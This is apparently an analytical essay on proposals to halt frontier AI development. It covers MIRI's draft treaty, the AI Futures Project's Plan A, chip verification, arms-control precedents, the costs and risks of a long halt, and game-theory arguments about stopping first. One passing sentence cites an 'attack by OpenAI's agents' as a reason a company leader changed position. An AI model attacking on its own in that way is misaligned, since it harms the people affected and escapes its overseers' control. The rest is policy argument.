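The weakest point of the draft treaty is its attempt to stop research. The computing power needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued for three years, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about eight weeks. The treaty therefore restricts research on more efficient algorithms and other methods of building frontier models, and would verify this partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Its drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, which makes the task more manageable. But inspectors cannot count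 ideas the way they count chips, and researchers can test many ideas on small machines that the treaty does not restrict.

The plan has also become weaker since it was published in November 2025. It assumes that governments act before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research by itself. If such an AI exists, inspectors have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which the drafters admit would be more invasive. By METR's estimate, AI caused most of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed now would probably need those controls from the start.

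Another difficulty is that the United States and China could apparently block inspections of their own sites. They would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty. The council makes its decisions by consensus, and one of its tasks is to approve surprise inspections. To compensate, the treaty lets each country use its own satellites and intelligence services to look for violations. If they found one, the members could respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and ultimately by disrupting the project.

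#### Plan A

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published an alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 90-page scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. In the subtitle, the project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of", as Timewell notes. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, though one "plausible enough to aim for".

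Plan A is mostly a slowdown. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI would still advance rapidly in the early 2030s. Governments would pause in the mid-2030s, when models matched human geniuses, and use the time for alignment research. The two countries would track 98.5% of the world's chips in audited data centres called whitesites. Mowshowitz adds, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that companies would publish their research, so nobody could gain much by hoarding an algorithm, and that each country could threaten to destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down.

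If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, tracking 98.5% of them would still leave 300,000 untracked, enough to perform the draft treaty's forbidden 10^24 operations in about two hours. That might be tolerable under Plan A, because the monitored projects would keep growing and a hidden one would fall behind. But under a complete halt, the hidden project would be the only one advancing and could eventually overtake everyone. MIRI's drafters therefore insist that the number of unmonitored chips matters, not only their share.

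The AI Futures Project considered a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S, and rejected it as unstable and too hard to win support for. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. He worries that researchers working with AI would converge on wrong answers about alignment and proceed anyway.

Plan A's weakest point is how governments would make decisions after the inspections. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing power visible but has no procedures for making decisions, and so is only half a deal. Two governments could agree on how many chips each has and still disagree about whether a model is safe enough to scale up. Friedman's bargaining problem applies here too, because every such decision would help one side more than the other.

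#### How ready is the technology?

Much of what either plan needs does not exist at scale. Plan A's technology for verification without trust would take one or two years to develop. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a hardware company's account of its own work, describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system taps the network traffic and recomputes some of the work to check that the chips did what their owner declared. The company is also working on ways to measure power use and to wipe memory between tasks so that nothing forbidden remains on a chip. It expects governments to combine such tools with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence, since no single method is likely to be enough.

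IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre, fund research into verification, and develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their help. Such monitoring would be useful even if China never signed an agreement.

Tracking chips has already proved difficult. Congress held angry hearings in early December over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, denied knowing about it, and Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips shipped there. If the United States can't reliably track chips sold by its own most valuable exporter, it can't safely assume it could find every chip in China. But export controls rely heavily on sellers to know their customers, whereas a treaty would add inspectors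 on both sides and require buyers to explain where their chips were.

Starting early would make a halt easier to enforce, because every year without a register of chips adds to the number that inspectors would later have to find. Plan A assumes that governments have about ten years before people can build useful computing power that nobody can track.

### Are arms-control treaties a good comparison?

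Arms control shows that rivals can limit weapons they badly want without trusting each other. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, has 191 parties and regular inspections. Most historians and diplomats think there would be more nuclear states without it. The START treaty of 1991 went further by committing the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their own arsenals.

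People count the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a success even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it and did the same. If MIRI is right, an AI treaty couldn't tolerate any such failure, because one violation that produced superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone with a lower p(doom) can accept an imperfect treaty, since in their view even a five-year delay would greatly reduce the risk.

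AI is also changing faster than nuclear weapons did. START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and nuclear weapons didn't change so much in that time that negotiators had to start again. At the rate METR currently estimates, AI time horizons would double 30 times in nine years. That trend is unlikely to last so long, but a treaty that defined dangerous AI by today's methods could still be out of date before anyone signed it.

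Data centres are also harder to inspect than missile silos. A silo is visible from a satellite and has one purpose, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a banned model, and the same chips can do both. The non-proliferation treaty could offer its members peaceful nuclear power in exchange for restraint. A halt on AI could offer the use of existing models, but not the better ones that companies and governments most want. Private companies own much of the technology and have the money and lobbyists to influence governments.

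A 1995 protocol prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people permanently is one partial precedent for banning a technology before it does harm. MIRI cites the protocol but acknowledges that it doesn't try to prevent every test or accidental development. Giving up one nasty weapon is also much easier than giving up the technology on which a country has staked its economic growth.

In some respects AI is easier to control than nuclear weapons. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of electricity and a supply chain with very few suppliers. Nobody has yet built what the treaty would forbid, so no government would have to give up a weapon it already relied on. But this also means that no disaster like Hiroshima has shown governments the danger. They would have to make large sacrifices to prevent something that many of their advisers consider science fiction. An expert quoted in CNA's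 *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties, which seems right on balance.

### Does calling a halt impossible keep it impossible?

Incrementalists argue that campaigners have limited political capital and waste it by demanding something no government will grant. A legislator who considers a global halt absurd may then refuse to consider smaller measures such as audits. Incrementalists also argue that modest laws build the institutions that stronger ones would need.

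Pause advocates reply that a halt is out of reach partly because influential people keep saying it is. A senator who would support a halt alongside forty colleagues may say nothing while nobody else does, and each senator's silence convinces the others that there is no support. The presidential hopefuls who neither backed nor attacked Sanders' proposal may be in this position. When critics object that America or China would never accept Plan A, Mowshowitz answers "Not with that attitude", and adds that anyone who is sure they wouldn't should start working on an alternative. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander asks readers to imagine telling their children that their generation rose to the occasion, and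 finds it worrying if they can't picture what that would have taken.

The argument applies to only some obstacles. If politicians are silent because other politicians are silent, a bold demand can get them to speak. It can't make inspectors better at finding hidden chips or remove a real conflict of interest between Washington and Beijing, though it might lead the two governments to try to resolve that conflict sooner.

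The range of politically acceptable positions can change quickly, as it did with data centres. In late 2025 Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on building them, and most Democrats whom reporters asked about it rejected the idea. By August 2026, candidates in both parties supported state-level pauses, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest sites. A halt on frontier AI would be harder to achieve. Voters turned against data centres because of effects they could see, including their electricity bills, whereas the risks of frontier AI are less visible. A state can also ban construction on its own territory without China's agreement, which a halt on frontier AI would need.

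Small demands can waste political capital too. In October, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might use up the best opportunity for regulation in years, because a Congress that had just passed a weak law would be slow to pass a strong one. Hendrycks tried narrow technical rules for years and watched companies defeat them.

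The two strategies conflict less in practice than in argument, because an incrementalist can support the first steps toward a halt without believing that one will ever follow. MIRI's treaty has a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building between governments. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Plan A, thinks it is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, since even a partial or badly executed version would help. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that investing in verification now could make later agreements possible by reducing their costs and the security risks of letting inspectors in.

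Both sides can find support in how company leaders' positions changed during 2026. In January, Amodei recommended transparency laws. By November he wanted a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a government power to block training runs, which most people in Washington would have called fantasy a year earlier. Anyone who was confident in January about what was politically possible should be less confident now. There is also little sign that the louder demands did damage. Sanders called for a halt in the summer, and the strongest bills so far appeared in the following months.

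But the leaders seem to have changed their minds mostly because of events, not because advocates refused to call a halt impossible. Amodei attributed his shift to faster progress and to the attack by OpenAI's agents. The White House changed course for a similar reason. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), it had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months until Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April. Advocates may have helped by having proposals ready when these events came, which is a good reason to draft treaties before governments are willing to sign them.

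The leaders also haven't really tested the claim that calling a halt infeasible helps make it so. They called for slower progress, and within three months the government had a task force, a deadline for auditors and a draft bill that would limit the growth of capabilities, even though the president had rejected a slowdown. Nobody knows what would have happened if they had asked for a halt. Amodei forecasts that a halt is infeasible, but he is one of the few people whose forecast affects the outcome. If the heads of the leading companies asked Congress to stop them all, they would remove much of the domestic opposition to a halt, but they would still have to persuade a president who wants to win and a Chinese government that suspects their motives.

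## Could a halt last too long or hand governments too much power?

A halt could easily last longer than its supporters intend. It is unlikely to last forever, because enforcing one for many decades would take more policing than most governments would accept. A halt of a few years would need inspectors at large data centres, while one lasting generations might need them in people's homes. Critics also point out that during a halt people would go on dying of diseases that better AI might have cured. How much weight to give those deaths depends partly on values, so evidence alone can't settle how long a halt should be.

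### Would a halt ever end?

Some pause advocates want a very long pause. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan to seek a global pause "hopefully lasting decades". People would use the time to study alignment, find ways to raise human intelligence, or "fortify" the pause so it could last indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) interprets them as wanting to build superintelligence eventually, "after some presumably very long delay".

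Other advocates want a short halt, and critics fear that it would become a long one by accident. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett saw a 10–50% chance that governments would restrict advanced AI in a way that delayed it by more than ten years and had no fixed end date. Barnett sorted past moratoria into two groups:

| Soon lifted | Became lasting bans |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research (1974) | Nuclear tests above ground (1958, then a treaty in 1963) |
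| Gain-of-function research, which makes germs more dangerous in order to study them (2014) | Human cloning |
| Some genetic screening in the United States (2013) | Editing genes that people pass on to their children |

AI differs from the technologies that have stayed banned. Cloning and heritable gene editing offend many people and have few potential customers, and no country would grow rich or win a war by allowing them. Nuclear testing is also a weaker precedent than it looks. The 1958 moratorium collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the treaty that followed reduced fallout but let its members keep their weapons and test them underground.

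But the moratoria that ended quickly are only mildly reassuring. Strict guidelines replaced the recombinant DNA moratorium within a year because scientists agreed on how to contain the organisms, whereas nobody knows what the equivalent guidelines for superintelligence would be.

Nuclear power is Barnett's most worrying comparison, because it is a valuable technology that some rich countries have largely stopped building. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a complete phase-out. The United States still allows new reactors, but its nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

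Barnett thought a halt on AI might drag on in the same way. Like Decker, Barnett expected a halt that required proof of safety to continue by default, because nobody could supply the proof. The compute overhang would make lifting the halt look more dangerous every year. People who feared for their jobs would also defend it, whatever its original purpose.

Grace thinks there is little risk that a halt would become permanent. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so great, she writes, "you're probably not going to forget about it". She also thinks the worry assumes that people today are much better than their successors at deciding what to do.

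Nuclear power is a partial counterexample, since Germany abandoned it even though nobody had forgotten about it. But Germany could get electricity from other sources, and countries that wanted reactors, such as China, went on building them. Superintelligence might have no good substitute, which would make people less likely to give it up permanently. On the other hand, a global halt would leave no country free to build it and show the others its benefits.

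A halt might also last too long because nobody had agreed on how to lift it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and favours restraint in principle, but thinks green-lighting is much harder to design. An international body that approved new models would probably have to see each country's algorithms and other secrets. Governments in a hurry might agree on red-lighting first and later find that they couldn't agree on green-lighting.

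Pause advocates who want the halt to end should therefore want the agreement to specify how it will end. An expiry date would be simpler, but development would then restart on that date even if no one had made it safe.

### Would investors come back?

In an essay of 30 November 2026, wolajacy argues that even a brief pause could stop AI progress for a long time by ending the investment boom. Chips get cheaper over the long run, but in the short run progress depends on growing investment, which depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. Investors would be slow to return once momentum was lost. Wolajacy concludes that "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a period in which funding for AI dries up.

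A crash seems plausible after a halt because, even if companies could keep selling access to their existing models, investors are also paying for the growth they expect from better ones. Bostrom adds that a recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, which would lead to more conflict.

Whether the money would stay away is much less clear. Funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it recovered both times. Barnett noted that the price of computation has historically halved every two to three years. At that rate, if the largest training budgets fell to a hundredth of their present size, companies could afford today's training runs again after 13 to 20 years. Barnett also cited an estimate, from computer vision, that better algorithms halve the computing power needed every nine months. If that continued too, the wait would be about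 four years. A crash would slow both trends by cutting research funding, so the wait could well be longer.

That is still a long delay for someone who wanted to stop for one year. But an advocate who hopes for a halt lasting decades might welcome the crash, because it would reduce the need for enforcement and leave less of an overhang.

### How much power would enforcement need?

Belrose argued in 2023 that enforcing a pause everywhere could lead to permanent global tyranny. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, raised a similar objection to Hendrycks at the DealBook Summit in November 2026. According to Constantin, Hodak said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

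The worry that a halt would give governments too much power is exaggerated for the first few years. Hendrycks wants to stop only the biggest training runs, which take place in large data centres owned by a few companies. Governments already inspect banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses without becoming tyrannies.

The objection gets stronger as training gets cheaper. Barnett suggested that developers might eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, a figure based on an estimate of the brain's computing power. That much computation cost about $1 million in 2023. If the price halved every two and a half years, the same computation would cost about $60,000 after ten years and $4,000 after twenty. A ban on chip production could push prices up, but Barnett thought technical progress might offset even an elevenfold increase within a decade.

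Better algorithms would bring the cost down even faster. Governments could stop such advances only by policing what researchers tell one another, which most people regard as free speech. Eventually inspectors would be looking for ordinary computers. Some owners of powerful home machines already fear having to register them.

Barnett recalled Bostrom's thought experiment about how a state might control cheap technologies that could destroy civilisation. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, and officers watch the footage whenever a computer flags something suspicious.

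One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted anything like that. This is a good reply to the fear of a sudden police state, but a weaker one if the police state develops gradually, with an agency gaining a little more power each time training gets cheaper. The reply also implies that a very long halt would probably fail, so a critic can't consistently treat both permanent tyranny and the collapse of the halt as the likely outcome.

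Barnett feared that the damage would outlast the halt, noting that eastern Germans still vote differently from western Germans decades after reunification. This example shows that a regime's influence can outlast the regime, but East Germany's police state fell within weeks once its citizens and Soviet backers stopped supporting it.

Carlsmith worries more about who would control AI development than about surveillance of citizens. Many international plans would concentrate power by centralising development, particularly if they allowed safety research and included a way to restart. A halt with no procedure for restarting is more likely to become permanent, but a body that can approve new models controls the only legal route to superintelligence. An exemption for national security would move AI development into the military, which Bostrom thinks could reduce democratic oversight and make an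 AI-assisted coup more likely.

#### What if nobody regulates AI?

Letting companies continue developing AI would concentrate power too. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the former White House staffer Dean Ball worried about "power imbalances" if AI companies reached valuations of $50 trillion. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* responds to two online commentators, janus and antra, who oppose a pause because it would empower governments and committees. It argues that a committee with a serious task can do good work, and that in a race the companies would make most of the decisions.

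In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that keeping humans in control means giving some group a way to steer. He agrees this is worrying and thinks people should work on finding the best way to do it.

Which danger is greater depends on how hard each would be to undo. Voters in a democracy, at least, can remove a government that abuses its inspection powers. They might have little power over a company or government that alone controlled a superintelligence. An unregulated race therefore looks like a greater threat to freedom than a halt of a few years. The comparison is much closer for a fifty-year halt, which nobody could enforce without controlling small computers.

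### What would people lose by waiting?

Medicine is probably the most important of the benefits that Amodei cites against a pause. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would therefore raise average life expectancy if:

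**(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any risk below about 97%. But that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. A gamble can also be terrible even if it raises average life expectancy. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once.

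Bostrom also uses the model to compare building superintelligence now with never building it. When he adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years, and longer if the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He often finds it best to develop the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers could study the real system during the pause. Someone who thinks merely testing a superintelligence could be fatal would reject that plan. Bostrom says his calculations don't settle what governments should do.

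The same delay would harm some people far more than others. A 20-year-old would probably outlive a ten-year halt, but an 80-year-old might not. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight would favour a shorter wait.

Medicine would still advance during a halt, especially if narrow systems such as AlphaFold were exempt. Hendrycks says most frontier companies assign few people to healthcare because their revenue comes from coding, and that some have a healthcare team of one person or none. If so, stopping their largest training runs would do little harm to current medical research, though it could delay discoveries that a much more capable system might make. Bostrom notes that if ordinary research were about to slow ageing dramatically, a wait of up to 50 years might make sense, because most people could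 still expect to be alive at the end of it.

Grace thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. She adds that bad rules would often slow AI by accident, which she sees as pushing in the same direction as a deliberate slowdown. Bostrom worries more about bad rules, which he fears could delay useful products and swamp safety teams with paperwork while doing nothing about the real danger.

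A rough calculation supports Grace on short halts. If AI could prevent every death, a two-year halt would result in about 124 million deaths. A 25% chance of AI killing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of 2 billion lives, and lowering that chance by 1.6 percentage points would save enough lives in expectation to justify the halt. But a 50-year halt would result in about 3.1 billion deaths, more than the 2 billion it could prevent. Someone defending a halt that long at this level of risk would have to count people who haven't been born yet, or doubt that AI would save nearly so many lives.

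### Where do the facts end and values begin?

Nobody has good answers yet about how quickly safety improves, how likely a halt is to become permanent or how many deaths AI would prevent, but these are factual questions, whereas how much future generations matter is a moral one. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point. In his 2026 paper he usually recommends a delay of a few years. The two conclusions differ mainly because the 2003 calculation included everyone who might ever live.

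Barnett objected that the earlier argument assumes an equally good civilisation would emerge after the delay. Someone who thinks human values are too fragile to entrust to AI should also worry about how those values might change over a million years.

People also disagree about how bad a lasting ban would be compared with extinction. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence is worse than a moderate existential risk, because everyone alive today would eventually die without it. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish for thousands of years without superintelligence would find a lasting ban disappointing but nowhere near as bad as extinction.

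A simple example shows how much these values matter. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 25% and halves with every five years of a halt, so that it falls by 3.2 percentage points in the first year and by less each year after that. Suppose also that each year brings a 0.5% chance that the halt becomes permanent. Another year is worthwhile if:

**fall in risk > 0.8% ÷ (1 + *w*) + 0.5% × *b***

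The 0.8% is roughly the share of people alive who die each year, on the generous assumption that AI would save all of them. The weight *w* is how much future generations matter compared with everyone alive now, and *b* is how bad a lasting ban is compared with extinction. The longest worthwhile halt is then:

| Weight of future generations (*w*) | If a lasting ban does no harm (*b* = 0) | If a lasting ban is as bad as extinction (*b* = 1) |
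|---|---|---|
| None | 11 years | 7 years |
| 10 times that of people alive now | 28 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 times that of people alive now | 60 years | 14 years |

Caring about future generations justifies a much longer halt only for someone who thinks a lasting ban would be much less bad than extinction. If the ban is as bad as extinction, future generations lose as much from either, and even giving their interests a weight of 1,000 justifies a halt of only 14 years. If the ban is a tenth as bad, the same weight justifies 30 years.

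How quickly the risk falls matters just as much. Someone who gives future generations no weight and sees no harm in a lasting ban would accept a halt of 11 years in this example, but only four if the risk halved every year, because there would soon be little left to gain from waiting. If the risk took 50 years to halve, they wouldn't want a halt at all.

With a starting risk of 25%, even the least patient person in the table would accept a seven-year halt, so differing values can't explain why someone who shares these factual assumptions would oppose a pause of a year or two. Values matter more when the starting risk is low. At 2%, someone who counted only people alive now would want no halt, while someone who gave future generations a weight of 1,000 and didn't mind a lasting ban would still accept 42 years.

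## Should one company or country stop if the others do not?

The United States could probably stop for a month or two, and resume if China didn't follow, without losing its lead, because the best American models are about six months ahead of China's. A single company would risk losing its lead sooner, since its closest rival may be only weeks behind. If one company stopped for good while the others continued, it would probably lose most of its influence and slow AI development very little.

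People often respond to proposals for a joint pause by arguing about a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter suggests that America and China both stop training new models, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. But in November 2026, a real dispute about stopping alone broke out between people who would mostly welcome a mutual pause. Alexander started it on 31 October with *Against SURA*.

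### Alexander's fallback plan

Alexander wants people to work for a global pause but to keep a fallback ready in case they fail. He calls the fallback Plan C, and it has four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. On the brink of superintelligence, they agree to stop together.
3. They spend their joint lead on alignment research, with help from the very advanced AI they have by then.
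4. Just before a less careful company would overtake them, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

This is the surgical pause from the 2023 debate, with companies in place of governments, so it also depends on knowing when AI is close to becoming dangerous and how long the lead is. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the world can't agree on a global pause in time. The lead would then be the only time available for a pause, so he objects to anything that gives it away.

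As Alexander describes it, SURA would require every company that takes alignment seriously to stop, and its employees to resign, even if the race went on without them. It would also require a country to ban or heavily restrict AI whether or not its rivals did. Alexander complains that its supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

He thinks opinion has shifted too far toward a pause. Until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for something like the fallback. After ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, a pause began to look achievable, and people rightly put more effort into it. He says newcomers now either haven't heard of the fallback or think it is a plot to speed up AI, while longtime members scorn it as if it had been debunked long ago.

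Mowshowitz agrees that many of the good futures depend on the fallback but doubts that stopping would harm it much. He thinks extreme versions of stopping might harm it, while reasonable ones probably help. For instance, a company that moved researchers from capabilities to alignment would have a stronger alignment team at the critical moment, which the fallback requires. Mowshowitz also points out that the world can prepare for both outcomes without every person or group doing so.

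Decker sides with Alexander for economic reasons. Monitoring more heavily and delaying whenever something looks risky both cost money, and companies can afford these precautions only if they have a lead and some market power. Decker expects that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

### How long are the leads?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. The scores below come from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and its October edition (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), except the Chinese model's, which comes from a comment on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026).

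| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 162 |

The table leaves out OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and any models that companies keep to themselves.

Moonshot was six months behind, since the first model to score above 162 came out on 23 April and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October. Between April and Anthropic's release on 9 November, the best score rose by nearly two points a month. At that rate, Anthropic's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals a little under three months of progress. But the two companies were tied for first in October, so one release can erase the lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month left by the time it wants to use its lead for alignment.

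The time this fallback offers therefore depends heavily on who joins. Anthropic alone might have a few weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together might have about six months, if no other American developer is closer behind than Moonshot. A company would gain far more time by persuading two rivals to join than it plausibly could by speeding up its own research.

Even six months is less than the year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference, and much less than the many years Lifland thinks are necessary. Alexander can fairly answer that a fallback only has to be better than having no plan.

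#### The lead over China

Most recent estimates put China between six months and a year behind the United States. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download, is 6–7 months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

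Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed only 6% worse than American ones in June, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). This is consistent with a six-month lag, because a small difference in benchmark scores can take a long time to close. But being ahead can mean several things. At the time, a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, topped the world ranking for one kind of coding.

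China is much further behind in computing power. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to help estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Chinese centre to stay far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) report that Huawei is on course to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

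This matters because catching up is easier than overtaking. Chinese companies can distil American models or copy published methods, but once they drew level they would have to make the next advance themselves, with about a seventh of the computing power. Worldwide additions of computing power have been growing about 2.5 times a year. If China's total grew that fast, it would take a little over two years to reach what the United States has today. (Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which would shorten the wait.)

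An American pause would probably slow China too. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal. If a third of Chinese progress depends on American progress, a three-month American pause would shorten the American lead by two months instead of three. Abu Baker concludes that a pause of about a month wouldn't risk the lead at all, and that the first stage of a slowdown needs only the American companies to coordinate. The first conclusion seems right on these figures. A year-long pause would be much riskier, since China could catch up well before it ended.

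### Does the fallback give everyone a reason to race?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that anybody could use the reasoning behind Plan C. He summarises it as "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". He finds Alexander's version wiser in tone than the openly nationalistic one but thinks the two amount to the same thing in practice.

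Buterin bases the objection on Alexander's own earlier writing. In the 2010s Alexander praised "asymmetric weapons" such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right. Violence and rhetoric are symmetric because they work equally well for everyone. Buterin argues that racing to build AI is symmetric too, since it works for anyone with enough chips, whatever their intentions. A Chinese company that considered itself the careful one could adopt Plan C word for word, and then both countries would be racing in order to be safe. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in this argument.

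Buterin's point is a little unfair as a description of Alexander's view. Companies following Plan C would stop at the brink and use their lead to work on alignment, which a nationalist would consider a waste. But until then their rivals would see only companies racing and have no way to check the promise to stop later. Chinese officials had already called the milder September proposals "fearmongering". Buterin's point is therefore stronger as a prediction of how rivals would react than as a moral charge.

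Alexander replied that he is in favour of mutually beneficial bargains, and accepted that the careful companies might fail to strike one. What he rejects is the idea that the better side should then "unilaterally surrender". Pace quotes the four comparisons he offered:

- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race.
- He thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender.
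- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but doesn't want one to disarm while its enemies keep theirs.
- He hates Twitter but stays, because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

Pace offered different comparisons on 3 December. In one, the Mexican government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A second group is arming to overthrow the government first, and promises to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest them too. In Pace's bluntest example, a company that works on AI safety starts to build a doomsday device because a rival is building one and the company considers its own staff "more upstanding".

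The two sets of comparisons differ in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would save Ukraine, but everyone may still die if the nicer company finishes its doomsday device first. So Alexander and Pace disagree largely about how dangerous superintelligence would be if careful people built it.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 40% if a careless one does. Suppose also that staying in the race raises the careful company's chance of being first by 30 percentage points. Staying then lowers the overall risk by 6 points, which is a good reason to stay unless the company's presence speeds up the race enough to add more than 6 points of risk whoever wins. If the risks are instead 90% and 95%, staying lowers the risk by only 1.5 points, and a slightly faster race would cancel the benefit. Someone with Yudkowsky's p(doom)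 should side with Pace for this reason alone. At lower levels of risk, the answer depends on how much one more competitor speeds up the others, which nobody has measured well.

### When would a first move bring others along?

If rivals would follow, stopping first is a good idea even for a company that cares only about its own interests. The tables below show two ways the choice might look to companies or countries A and B. The first number in each pair is the value of the result to A, and the second is its value to B. As in the earlier example of two governments, each side gets 100 if both stop and 40 if both race, and a side that stops alone gets 20. The tables differ only in the value of racing alone.

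**Prisoner's dilemma: racing alone is worth 120**

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 100, 100 | 20, 120 |
| **A races** | 120, 20 | 40, 40 |

**Stag hunt: racing alone is worth 80**

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 100, 100 | 20, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B stops, A gets 120 by racing and 100 by stopping. If B races, A gets 40 by racing and 20 by stopping. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 40, although both would prefer the 100 they would get if both stopped. If A stops first and does nothing else, B races and gets 120, while A gets 20.

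In the stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if the other stops, but both may still race because each expects the other to. A can break this deadlock by stopping first, as long as B can see that A has really stopped. B then gets 100 by stopping or 80 by racing, so it stops too. Each side ends up with 100 instead of the 40 it would get if both raced.

A usually won't know which game it is in. Let *q* be the probability that B would follow, and let *c* be what A loses by stopping if B doesn't. A gains 60 if B follows, so stopping first is worthwhile if:

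***q* > *c* ÷ (60 + *c*)**

If A stops for good, *c* is 20, and A needs to think there is more than a 25% chance that B will follow. If A stops briefly, *c* might be only 2, and a chance of just over 3% is enough.

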